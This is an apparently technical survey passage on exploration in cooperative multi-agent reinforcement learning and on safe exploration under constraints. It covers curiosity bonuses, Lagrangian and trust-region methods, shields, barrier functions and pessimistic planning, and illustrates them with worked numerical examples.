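Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-driven Exploration*, wanted a signal that reflects interactions between agents without covering every joint situation. Their method, EMC, trains a VDN-style sum on the task reward alone. A second set of networks Q̃ᵢ learns to copy each agent's values, and the shared bonus is the average copying error over n agents:

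bonus = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖ Q̃ᵢ(hᵢ, ·) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·) ‖

When a team's value is the sum of its agents' values, each agent's values depend partly on what its teammates do. These values therefore shift where agents affect one another, and the copies trained to predict them lag behind. EMC also stores the best return seen from each state so that the team can learn quickly from rare successes.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where a wall hides two agents from each other. The team earns 10 if both agents reach their goals at the same step and loses p if only one does. When p was small, random network distillation worked well enough, whether it used the global state or each agent's own history. When p was 2, only the versions with EMC's bonus learned to win. Random network distillation on the global state spread visits over all combinations of positions. On individual histories, it drew the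 agents toward their goals but did not encourage them to arrive together.

On 17 StarCraft II maps, EMC did best on six, tied for best on eight and did worse on three. It failed on a very hard map without the curiosity bonus, but epsilon-greedy exploration was enough on easy maps.

EMC also resisted noise better than versions that used the Q-values' prediction error directly, which got stuck in a region with random rewards. The noisy road in the two-taxi task helps explain this, because single penalties there vary more than four times as much as the critics' estimates. EMC's copies follow a smoothed version of those estimates, which varies even less.

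The memory is more vulnerable to noise, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may cause problems in random environments. After one lucky run on the rover's steep slope, it would record a return of 10, although the true average is 0.

### Results on common benchmarks

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, with five training runs each. Four of the algorithms add an exploration method to a standard one. EMC uses curiosity, MASER sets subgoals based on Q-values, EOI rewards individuality, and CDS rewards diversity while agents share useful experience. The table averages their published scores over seven foraging and three warehouse tasks, with the score of the underlying algorithm in brackets:

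| Exploration method | Built on | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMC | QPLEX | 0.20 (0.32) | 0.6 (4.4) |
| CDS | QPLEX | 0.13 (0.32) | 11.8 (4.4) |
| MASER | QMIX | 0.01 (0.29) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| EOI | MAA2C | 0.07 (0.63) | 6.3 (3.5) |

All four lowered performance on foraging, although its sparse rewards are the kind of problem they are meant to solve. CDS and EOI helped in the warehouse, but results there varied widely between runs. EMC took an average of 19 days to train on the warehouse tasks, compared with less than three for QPLEX.

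Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor results of EMC and MASER to their reliance on Q-values. Until a team has found some rewards, its Q-values contain little information about the task, so a bonus based on them guides exploration arbitrarily. But Papadopoulos and colleagues used the settings recommended for hard tasks in the original papers, without extensive tuning. The poor results may therefore be partly due to a bonus weight that was chosen for StarCraft and does not suit foraging.

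The benchmark did not include EMAX, which uses the spread of an ensemble's estimates to guide exploration, so it does not show whether uncertainty estimates work better than novelty bonuses. Newer papers are hard to compare because they use different tasks. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), for example, tests a curiosity method on 15 tasks from three other collections, all modified to make rewards sparse.

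### Dividing exploration among agents

If two robots have to search ten rooms and each follows its own novelty bonus, both may search all ten. Sharing their visit counts does not help if they then always go to the same room. If they plan to split up, they need only five rounds. Moving a heavy object instead requires both robots to be in the same place at the same time.

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, try to pay each agent only for its own contribution. They compare the agent's new observation oᵢ with its previous one õᵢ, given what its teammates observe now:

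cᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ)

To estimate this, the method compresses each agent's observation into four numbers and counts how many past observations lie near the new one and near the old one. Teammates' observations help set the distance that counts as near. The method then turns the difference, cᵢ, into the reward log(1 + exp(−cᵢ)), capped at 5. The agent earns about 2.2 if two past observations lie near the new one and 20 lie near the old one, and about 0.1 if the counts are reversed.

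In tasks with sparse team rewards, agents trained this way learned faster and earned much more reward than agents rewarded only for varying their own observations. Combining the two rewards worked even better. It is less clear how well the reward prevents duplication, because the counts cover only the agent's own past observations. A robot may earn as much in a room that its partner has already searched as in a new one.

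MAVEN (2019) coordinates exploration by giving all agents the same random variable, so they commit to one joint strategy for a whole episode. According to *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), MAVEN doesn't encourage agents to visit new states and still has to search the space of joint behaviours.

Agents can also explore too much at once. If each agent independently departs from the team's plan on 10% of steps, two agents both follow it on 81% of steps, eight agents on 43% and 27 agents on 6%. If agents took turns exploring, the whole team would follow the plan on 90% of steps, but they would not discover a way to lift an object that requires two of them to try something new together.

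### How large the bonus should be

A bonus that is too large changes the task. If a robot can get a reward of 0.5 a round by lifting a light object but gets a bonus of 0.6 for visiting new places, it will keep wandering. Hao and colleagues found that novelty bonuses can help greatly when rewards are sparse but, for this reason, can make results worse in ordinary environments.

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weight automatically, both for the team and for each agent. Agent i learns from r + β wᵢ rᵢⁿᵒᵛ. The common weight β falls as the team's smoothed return R rises past a target:

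β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) / (1 + exp(−κ(R_target − R)))

The individual weight wᵢ depends on how steady the agent's bonus is. If the bonus has mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, then

qᵢ = mᵢ² / (mᵢ² + sᵢ²) and wᵢ = 1 + λ(qᵢ − 0.5), usually kept between 0.1 and 2

With λ = 3, an agent whose bonus has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets a weight of 1.9, while an agent with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.1. The bonus is based on successor distance, a learned measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. Agents earn a larger bonus for states far from everything they have visited in the episode.

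Oh and colleagues ran ten training runs per method on seven tasks:

| Task | No bonus | Fixed β = 0.1 | Team schedule only | Individual weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 8 agents | −1477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Tag, 6 agents | 3622 | 3542 | 3392 | 3823 | 4930 |
| Combat, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| Combat, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
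| Ant | 1659 | 2509 | 2583 | 2577 | 2940 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1540 | 1690 | 1342 | 1846 |
| Cheetah | 2720 | 2746 | 2762 | 2589 | 2870 |

The full method was the only one that was best or statistically tied for best on every task, but it clearly beat all the others only on tag. In the corridor, where eight agents have to pass through a bottleneck, it was statistically tied with the fixed bonus, though results with the fixed bonus varied three times as much between runs.

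The schedule barely changes β on some tasks. The corridor's settings let β range from 0.1 to 0.5, but the formula still gives 0.46 at the method's average final return. Oh and colleagues nevertheless describe a typical run in which β fell almost to its minimum. In the combat tasks, returns vary too little to change β at all.

The individual weights don't keep the team's total fixed, so if many agents have noisy bonuses, the whole team explores less. This reduced exploration may explain the entire benefit in the 27-agent task, since a small fixed bonus for every agent scored just as well. Shuffling the weights among the agents would show whether it matters which agent gets which weight.

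An agent can also have a steady bonus when it has nothing left to learn. If its bonus is always 0.01, it still gets almost the highest possible q. In the corridor, the agents at the bottleneck had the noisiest bonuses because their progress depended on teammates, so the method made them explore less. EMAX would tend to make them explore more, because it treats variation caused by teammates as a sign that cooperation might help. The q-based method also depends heavily on its novelty signal. When entropy, random network distillation or visit counts replaced successor distance, average returns in the corridor fell to between −1,097 and −1,626.

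Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, do without a bonus weight. Their method, EFXplorer, maximises exploration on the condition that the team's task performance does not fall below that of a reference policy, such as the previous one. Each agent learns from the smaller of two numbers:

min { A(s, a), Eᵢ − zᵢ }

A is how much more the joint action earns on the task than the reference policy would on average. Eᵢ is the exploration reward the agent expects from then on, and zᵢ is its remaining exploration budget, which serves as a target. If the task is going badly, A is smaller and the agent learns only from the task. The algorithm adjusts the targets toward the most exploratory episode whose return exceeded the reference. EFXplorer outperformed strong baselines in three collections of cooperative tasks.

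This rule protects what the team can already do, but it gives up the main advantage of optimism. Suppose the robots earn 0.5 a round from the light object and lose 1 each time one of them lifts the heavy object alone. Until they lift it together, A is negative for lifting, so they learn to avoid it. Unless they happen to lift at the same step, they will keep earning 0.5 a round and never find out what the heavy object is worth.

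## What safe exploration means for several agents

Safe exploration means gathering data while keeping to stated safety constraints during learning as well as after it. In most of the tasks so far, agents lose only time or reward when an attempt fails, but cars that explore can also hit each other, and later success can't undo a crash. Researchers define keeping to a constraint in several ways. With more than one agent, the designer also has to decide whether the constraint applies to each agent, to the team or to a whole population.

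### Competing definitions

Most work starts from a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal to the reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, the agent maximises its reward subject to

C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Suppose two cars learn to cross a junction over 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, and the designer tolerates one collision per 100 episodes, so d = 0.01. The main definitions permit very different amounts of damage:

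| Requirement | What it permits during training |
|---|---|
| The final policy has an expected cost of at most 0.01 | Any number of collisions before then |
| Every policy has an expected cost of at most 0.01 | About 100 collisions |
| The total excess over 0.01 grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Many early collisions, if the average excess shrinks toward zero |
| Each step is safe with probability 99.9% | About 1,000 unsafe steps |
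| All steps of the whole run are safe, with probability 99.9% | No collisions, except in one run out of 1,000 |

*SHAPO* (2026) points out that the usual formulation limits only the cost of the final policy, although every earlier policy also does damage. It therefore defines the main aim of safe exploration as keeping the total cost during training low while learning a policy that earns a high reward.

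An expected cost also does not show how harm is distributed. A policy that causes damage of 1 in every episode has the same expected cost as one that causes damage of 100 in one episode out of 100. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises this and proposes measuring the expected length of the longest run of unsafe steps. A car that leaves its lane for ten steps in a row scores 10, while one that leaves it for one step on ten separate occasions scores 1.

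Some definitions limit the actual total cost instead of its average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraints under which the total may exceed a threshold only with a small probability, and *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that must hold with probability 1, even during training. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasises constraints that apply in every state for driving and robot manipulation. *FISAR* (2020) notes that a designer can rewrite such a constraint as a cumulative one by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and adding up the costs without discounting. The two versions are equivalent when the limit is 0, because an expected count of zero leaves no chance of an unsafe step, but any higher limit allows some chance of one.

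### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

There are two ways to add up violations over K episodes with policies π₁ to π_K:

net violation = Σₖ [ C(πₖ) − d ]

total violation = Σₖ max( 0, C(πₖ) − d )

Suppose a learner alternates between policies whose expected cost is 0.1 above the limit and 0.1 below it. After 1,000 episodes, its net violation is 0 and its total violation is 50. After 10,000 episodes, the net is still 0, but the total is 500. A learner with a proven bound on net violation can therefore still break the limit in every second episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the previous one.

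This alternation is a known weakness of the Lagrangian method, the most common way to enforce a limit. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ(C(π) − d), and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ after each round:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η(C(π) − d) )

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.05, and a dangerous shortcut earns one extra unit of reward per unit of cost. If the shortcut puts the cost 2 above the limit, each update raises λ by 0.1, so the shortcut stays worthwhile for about ten updates. The agent then stops taking it, the cost drops below the limit, and λ falls until the shortcut is worthwhile again. The average of all the policies converges to a good solution, but the current policy can keep oscillating around it.

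Müller and colleagues damp the swings by shrinking λ slightly at every update and rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random. They prove that the total violation then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for one agent with finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits. The undamped method did not achieve this in their simulations of simple environments. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives their bound as roughly T^0.93 after T episodes. At that rate, halving the average violation per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, so the theorem guarantees little about any realistic training run.

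### Individual, team and population constraints

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action, so other agents affect its costs only by changing later states. Gu and colleagues also warn that agents that are individually safe can be dangerous together, as when two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other.

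Suppose two cars each have a constraint that forbids entering an occupied junction. If both find the junction empty and enter at the same time, they collide even though neither has violated its constraint.

Penalizing each car for the crash itself fixes only part of the problem. Suppose each car independently enters 10% of the time, so they collide in 1% of encounters, and the limit on collisions is 10%. Either car could start entering every time and still meet the limit if the other did not change, but if both did this at once, they would collide in every encounter.

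A team constraint applies to the joint action. If the cars enter independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the constraint requires p₁p₂ ≤ 0.1. One car may then always enter if the other enters 10% of the time, or each may enter 30% of the time. The constraint limits how often both cars enter but does not specify which one should give way.

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* that safety in a cooperative team concerns the team as a whole, since one collision can make the whole team fail. A shared limit is also more flexible than individual limits. If ten rovers may have 20 collisions between them, one rover in a crowded area can have four while the others have fewer, which individual limits of two each would forbid. This flexibility is a disadvantage when one agent works near people, because all 20 collisions could happen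 there.

With thousands of agents, a designer may constrain only how they are distributed. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, require

h(μₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t

where μₜ is the distribution of agents over states and h measures its safety margin. For example, h can require the agents to stay spread out, or to stay close to a distribution that a regulator has approved. Jusup and colleagues apply this to a simulated ride-hailing fleet, built on vehicle data from Shenzhen, that has to keep serving areas with little demand.

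A population constraint suits coverage and congestion, but vehicles still need separate protection against collisions. The distribution of 1,000 vehicles across 100 districts can be described with only 100 numbers, while the vehicles form 499,500 pairs. Those 100 numbers barely change if two vehicles crash at a junction.

### When the fallback depends on others

A common way to keep a learner safe is to give it a fallback. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a single agent switches to a conservative policy when needed to stay within its cost budget. For cars, the obvious fallback is to stop.

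Stopping may be dangerous if other agents do not cooperate. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes hard, and the driver behind, at the same speed and with equally good brakes, reacts one second later. The second car travels 20 metres further before stopping, so it hits the first if the gap between them is smaller than that. A car that stops inside a junction also blocks crossing traffic. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of merging into a busy lane. Forcing the merge may provoke a driver to block it, while hesitating may prompt others to speed up and close the gap.

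An agent's fallback is therefore safe on its own only if it works whatever the other agents do. Otherwise, it has to be part of a joint plan that the others will follow. The plan doesn't have to stop every agent; at the junction, only one car has to wait. If both cars follow the same rule and wait for each other, they are safe but never cross.

### Safety methods that do not measure uncertainty

Several widely used methods enforce constraints without estimating the agents' epistemic uncertainty. They are the natural baseline for methods that plan with confidence bounds.

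| Method | What the designer must supply | What can happen early in training |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | A cost signal and a limit | Any violation, until the penalty is large enough |
| MACPO | A cost signal, a limit and, for the full guarantee, a safe first policy | In theory, no policy over the limit; in practice, violations from an unsafe start or poor estimates |
| Shield | A model of which actions lead to danger, and a safe replacement | No violations if both are correct |
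| Control barrier function | The dynamics and a measure of the distance from danger | No violations if the dynamics are correct and an allowed action always exists |

#### Penalties and trust regions

Gu and colleagues introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrangian penalty to MAPPO, which trains policies directly. It makes an action more likely if the action's advantage in reward exceeds λ times its advantage in cost, where an advantage is the difference from the current policy's average. It also clips each update to keep the new policy close to the old one.

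MACPO treats the limit as a condition that every update must meet:

1. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
2. Each agent in turn looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, taking into account the updates that earlier agents have just made.
3. It considers only policies that are close to its old one and whose estimated cost is within the limit. This neighbourhood is called a trust region.
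4. If no such policy exists, the agent makes an update that only lowers its cost.

The theory behind MACPO bounds agent i's expected cost after all the agents have moved from the joint policy π to π′:

Cᵢ(π′) ≤ Cᵢ(π) + Lᵢ + ν Σₕ Dₕ, with ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)²

Lᵢ is the estimated change in cost from agent i's own update. Dₕ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between agent h's old and new policies across all states. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A is the largest absolute value of the cost advantage. The last term covers what Lᵢ leaves out, including the effects of the other agents' updates. This term rules out the disastrous change at the junction, because the divergence is infinite when a car that used to wait 90% of the time never waits.

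The bound is extremely conservative. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If the current cost is 1 below the limit and Lᵢ is 0, the agents' divergences can total at most about 0.000025. Computing the largest divergence over all states is also infeasible in large problems. The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average divergence and approximates the cost, so an update can push the true cost over its limit. Even the exact theorem bounds only the expected cost, so a collision can still happen in a particular episode.

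Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots in which different agents control different parts of the body, with five runs per task. Both methods quickly learned to meet the constraints, even from unsafe starting policies. MACPO lowered its costs more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian sometimes failed to enforce the limit early in training because it took only five gradient steps per update. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, which trains without constraints and often exceeded the limits.

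#### Shields

A shield checks each action the agents choose before they carry it out and replaces any that could lead to danger. As *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains, any policy is safe under a shield, both during learning and after deployment. The agents can therefore begin with completely random policies. At the junction, a shield that observes both cars would let one enter and hold the other back.

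A central shield becomes harder to compute as cars are added. If each car can be in 100 places, the shield has to cover 10,000 combinations of positions for two cars and ten billion for five. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reduces the computation with factored shields, each of which monitors one part of the map. A car joins a shield when it enters that shield's area and leaves the shield when it exits. If an action is unsafe, the shield replaces it with a default such as staying put, so the method still has the problem of finding a default that is safe in traffic.

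*Compositional Shielding* also proposes a way to train agents whose dependencies form no cycles. A line of cars meets this condition if each car has to react only to the one ahead, but two cars at a junction do not, because each one's safe choice depends on the other's. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to reduce both the outside knowledge that shields need and the effort of coordinating them.

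#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. In a simple version, the agent may take only actions that satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

If h starts positive, it can then never become negative. The method usually picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Suppose two cars are 30 metres apart, driving toward each other, and must stay at least 10 metres apart. If h is the distance minus 10, h is now 20. With α = 0.6, h may fall to 8 in one step, so the gap may shrink by 12 metres. If each car assumes that the other is standing still and advances 12 metres, the gap shrinks to 6 metres, which breaks the constraint. They stay safe if each advances at most 6 metres, but each has to know that the other will do the same.

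A central controller could divide the distance between the agents, but this may be infeasible when communication is slow or some agents don't cooperate, as Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*. They instead give each agent several barrier functions based on local information. Their agents stayed safe in a simulated collision-avoidance task with cooperative agents and obstacles.

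According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), strong guarantees of this kind often require substantial knowledge of the system and can make agents overcautious. Learned barriers are easier to scale but give weaker guarantees. Constraints that couple several agents are still an open problem.

### Which agent should change its behaviour

When a safety constraint applies to the whole team, a violation doesn't show which agent should act differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates this with three robots pushing a shared load toward an obstacle. One robot should steer the load aside while the other two keep pushing. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the robots get stuck.

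SafeDiSTL divides the penalty as follows:

1. It charges the team only when a violation is worse than any earlier in the episode. If the load overlaps the obstacle by 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.3 metres, the costs are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.
2. It differentiates through a simulation of the episode to find how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin.
3. It divides each step's cost in proportion. If the robots' influences are 3, 1 and 1, they receive 60%, 20% and 20% of the cost.
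4. It updates λ using the team's undivided cost.

Zheng and colleagues trained each method for 15 million steps in six runs, then tested it from 500 starting positions per run. A "safe success" means that the load reached the goal without touching an obstacle:

| Method | Goal reached, one obstacle | No contact, one obstacle | Safe success, one obstacle | Safe success, three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
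| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 3.5% |

MACPO's failure contrasts with its near-zero costs in 2021, so good results on individual costs may not carry over to shared ones. In a traffic task, all three constrained methods learned to avoid overloading a city centre, but SafeDiSTL kept 71% of unconstrained MAPPO's throughput, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian each kept less than half.

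The table does not isolate the benefit of dividing the blame, because the other constrained methods used ordinary per-step costs instead of SafeDiSTL's worst-violation cost. It also reports results only for trained policies, so it does not show how often the load hit obstacles during training. SafeDiSTL measures the size of each robot's influence but not its direction, so a robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer.

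### Why constrained agents stop exploring

In the earlier example of two robots beside a heavy object, suppose a joint lift earns a reward of 1, a lone lift tips the object over at a cost of 1, and the partner lifts once in 60 steps. An attempt to lift then brings an average reward of 1/60 and an average cost of 59/60, so doing nothing is better once λ exceeds 1/59, or about 0.017. The partner also learns to do nothing, which makes joint lifts even rarer. The robots end up satisfying the constraint without learning to lift the object together.

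Aydeniz and colleagues observed this kind of failure in games with an adversary, where constrained agents stood still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed the task.

A common remedy is to reward each policy for its entropy, which makes its actions more random. This keeps agents moving but also causes accidents. If six rovers each act at random 5% of the time, they take 24 random actions in an 80-step episode. If one in ten causes a collision, the team averages 2.4 collisions per episode from noise alone. With a limit of 2, λ keeps rising because the entropy reward keeps producing the noise. Random actions also rarely produce a joint lift.

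Aydeniz and colleagues instead reward agents for novel observations. Their method, E2C, adds this reward to Lagrangian MAPPO. In simple tasks, the reward is 1/n for an observation that the agent has seen n times in the episode. In more complex tasks, it is log(1 + D), where D is the distance to the k-th most similar earlier observation. E2C learns one Lagrange multiplier and one joint cost estimate when the constraint applies to the team, or a separate multiplier and cost estimate for each agent when the constraints are individual.

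The E2C experiments cover six domains, with ten runs per method. In the first, several rovers have to observe a target at the same time. In the next three, cooperative agents face an adversary that is also learning. They have to reach a landmark while misleading the adversary, reach a landmark while the adversary pushes them away, or catch faster prey. In the last two, a pair of agents controls the joints of a simulated ant or cheetah.

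In the rover tasks, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO at about half the cost, which is the source of the headline result of up to 50% fewer unsafe behaviours. But unconstrained MAPPO had no cost penalty to discourage collisions, so much of the reduction may come from E2C's constraint rather than its novelty reward.

Comparisons with other constrained agents are more informative. When there were six rovers, each target needed two of them and the limit was strict, constrained MAPPO without an entropy reward had slightly lower costs than E2C but did much worse on the task. Adding the entropy reward gave the worst performance of all, and the multipliers grew without bound. When each target needed four rovers and the limit was looser, costs were similar, but E2C still did better on the task. Novelty rewards therefore seem to help constrained teams mainly by keeping them from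 giving up on the task, rather than by making each attempt safer.

Team constraints gave better results than individual ones in the hardest rover task, with ten rovers and four needed per target. In two of the three games, the type of constraint made no significant difference.

E2C doesn't guarantee safety early in training, because its multiplier rises only after the agents have violated the limit. Its novelty reward also doesn't distinguish useful discoveries from dangerous ones. A robot that has never tipped an object over would earn this reward for doing so, and only the penalty would discourage it from trying.

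Son and colleagues' EFXplorer also combines exploration with a constraint, but the constraint protects the team's task reward, not its safety. Their experiments are still relevant because they tried a Lagrangian version of the same idea. It was very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, and coordination could collapse unless that value was high. Earlier work used EFXplorer's kind of rule for safety, without a multiplier, by maximising the smaller of two margins:

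min { d − C(π), J(π) − z }

Here J(π) is the expected reward and z is a reward target that the algorithm raises as far as it can while keeping both margins nonnegative. A high reward therefore cannot compensate for breaking the cost limit, although it can when λ is too small. Son and colleagues leave it to future work to combine exploration and safety constraints in one such framework.

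## Staying safe by planning for the worst plausible case

A Lagrangian penalty rises only after agents have broken a limit. Agents that measure their epistemic uncertainty can rule out a policy before trying it, by calculating how much harm it would do under the least favourable model that still fits the data. Let M be the confidence set, which contains every model of the environment that remains plausible. The agents may use a policy π only if

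max C(π, f) ≤ d, taking the maximum over all models f in M

where C(π, f) is the policy's expected cost under model f and d is the limit. Among the permitted policies, they choose the one with the highest plausible reward. They are pessimistic about the constraint and optimistic about the reward because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If they overrate a reward, they have a disappointing episode and correct the estimate. If they underrate a danger, they may crash. As data accumulate, M shrinks, the worst plausible costs fall, and the agents may use more policies.

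Suppose two robots carry a heavy load across a warehouse and may drop it on at most 5 trips in 100. Their model gives these ranges:

| Route | Reward per trip | Drops per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Gentle slope | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Steep ramp | 4 to 9 | 2 to 12 |

The robots could earn the most on the ramp, but 12 drops would break the limit, so they may use only the other two routes. They take the main aisle and earn 5.

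### Exploring to enlarge the safe set

If the robots pursue only reward, they will always take the main aisle. The gentle slope earns at most 3, so optimism gives them no reason to try it. But a few trips there would show how the load shifts when it tilts. That might narrow the ramp's range to between 2 and 4 drops, and the robots could then use it. Some exploration must therefore aim to enlarge the safe set, even where the reward is low. Three recent single-agent papers show different ways of combining exploration with caution.

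In *ACTSAFE* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues divide learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task. From its permitted policies, it picks the one that it expects to pass through the most uncertain states and actions, which maximises

E[ Σₜ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ]

where σ is the model's standard deviation for the next state. In the warehouse, this rule would send the robots to the gentle slope. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward within the enlarged set.

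The theory starts from a few policies already known to be safe and certifies others that behave similarly. If a known policy has a worst-case cost of at most 6 and the limit is 10, the agent may also use any policy that could add at most 4 to that cost. Under smoothness assumptions, every episode stays within the limit with high probability, and the agent ends up with a policy close to the best one it could have certified. However, the bound on the number of episodes needed is loose. It grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

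When As and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, using Gaussian processes, it incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average prediction did, so the pessimism mattered. But pessimism also reduced the reward earned afterwards. For tasks with camera images, they used neural networks and first let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement. The agent then broke the limits much less than earlier methods did, but a robot that has to be safe from its first step would need to get the initial data in some other way.

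A separate expansion stage can also waste time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out that an agent ignores the task during this stage and may perform arbitrarily badly. Its method, SOOPER, relies on a conservative fallback policy, for example one trained in a simulator. Before each action, the agent adds the safety cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback. It takes the action only if the total is below the limit. If the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred 4, it may take an action estimated to add 5, but the fallback takes over if the estimate is 7.

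The agent learns its main policy inside its own model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over. At that point, it receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn, so it learns to avoid such situations if it can safely earn more. A single objective covers both the task and expansion:

reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) ‖σ(s, a)‖

Here λ₁ weights ordinary exploration and λ₂ weights expansion. A large enough bonus would send the robots to the gentle slope, but they would go back to the main aisle once they had little left to learn there. Because there is no stage without reward, the paper can bound the total regret over all N episodes. The bound grows roughly as √N if the dynamics are easy enough to learn.

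SOOPER also worked on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as its fallback policy and met the safety constraint throughout. But the tyres did not move, so the test does not show whether the fallback would be safe among other cars.

*SHAPO* makes the policy update pessimistic but provides no safety guarantee. It first shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers performance most. It then computes the gradient at this worse policy and uses it to update the original one. The paper's derivation for a simple normally distributed policy shows that this gives more weight to rare accidents and less to rare successes. With a shift of 0.1, an action three standard deviations from the mean has 30% more influence on the update if it turned out badly and 24% less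 if it turned out well. The influence of actions one standard deviation from the mean barely changes.

Adding this update to existing methods improved safety, reward or both on four simulated tasks, and episodes with very high costs became less common. But the usual version keeps the size of the shift fixed, so it does not become less cautious as data accumulate. Under the paper's approximation, the same shift corresponds to the worst 16% of plausible cases after 100 independent observations and the worst 0.08% after 1,000. A variant that fixes the percentage instead, which shrinks the shift over time, also beat the standard update.

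### SafeMaC: certifying places one step at a time

A team can enlarge its safe set faster than a single agent because its members can share measurements. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) applies this to agents that must spread out to monitor an area. In its example, drones must monitor gorilla nests while avoiding bad weather, and the locations of both are unknown at first.

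The area is a grid in which each cell v has a density of nests ρ(v) and a safety value q(v), both unknown. A cell is safe if q(v) ≥ 0. Each drone covers all cells within a certain distance of it, and the team's score is the total density it covers, counting overlaps once. The method, SafeMaC, fits one Gaussian process to the density and another to the safety value. The second process gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on q for each cell.

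#### From a measurement to a safe set

The method assumes that q changes by at most L per unit of distance. Starting from a set S of cells, it computes two new sets:

pessimistic set = { v : l(z) − L d(v, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S }

optimistic set = { v : u(z) − ε − L d(v, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S }

where d(v, z) is the distance between the cells and ε is a small margin that keeps drones from getting stuck on cells that are barely safe. The pessimistic set contains the cells that the data certify as safe, and the drones may enter only these. The optimistic set contains the cells that might still turn out to be safe. Each drone has its own version of both sets, because it must also be able to reach a cell and return through certified cells.

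Suppose a cell has a lower bound of 0.3 and q can change by at most 0.1 per cell. Three cells away, q is at least 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0, so that cell is safe. Four cells away, the lower bound is −0.1, so the measurement does not certify that cell. If distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves, this measurement certifies 25 cells, including the measured one.

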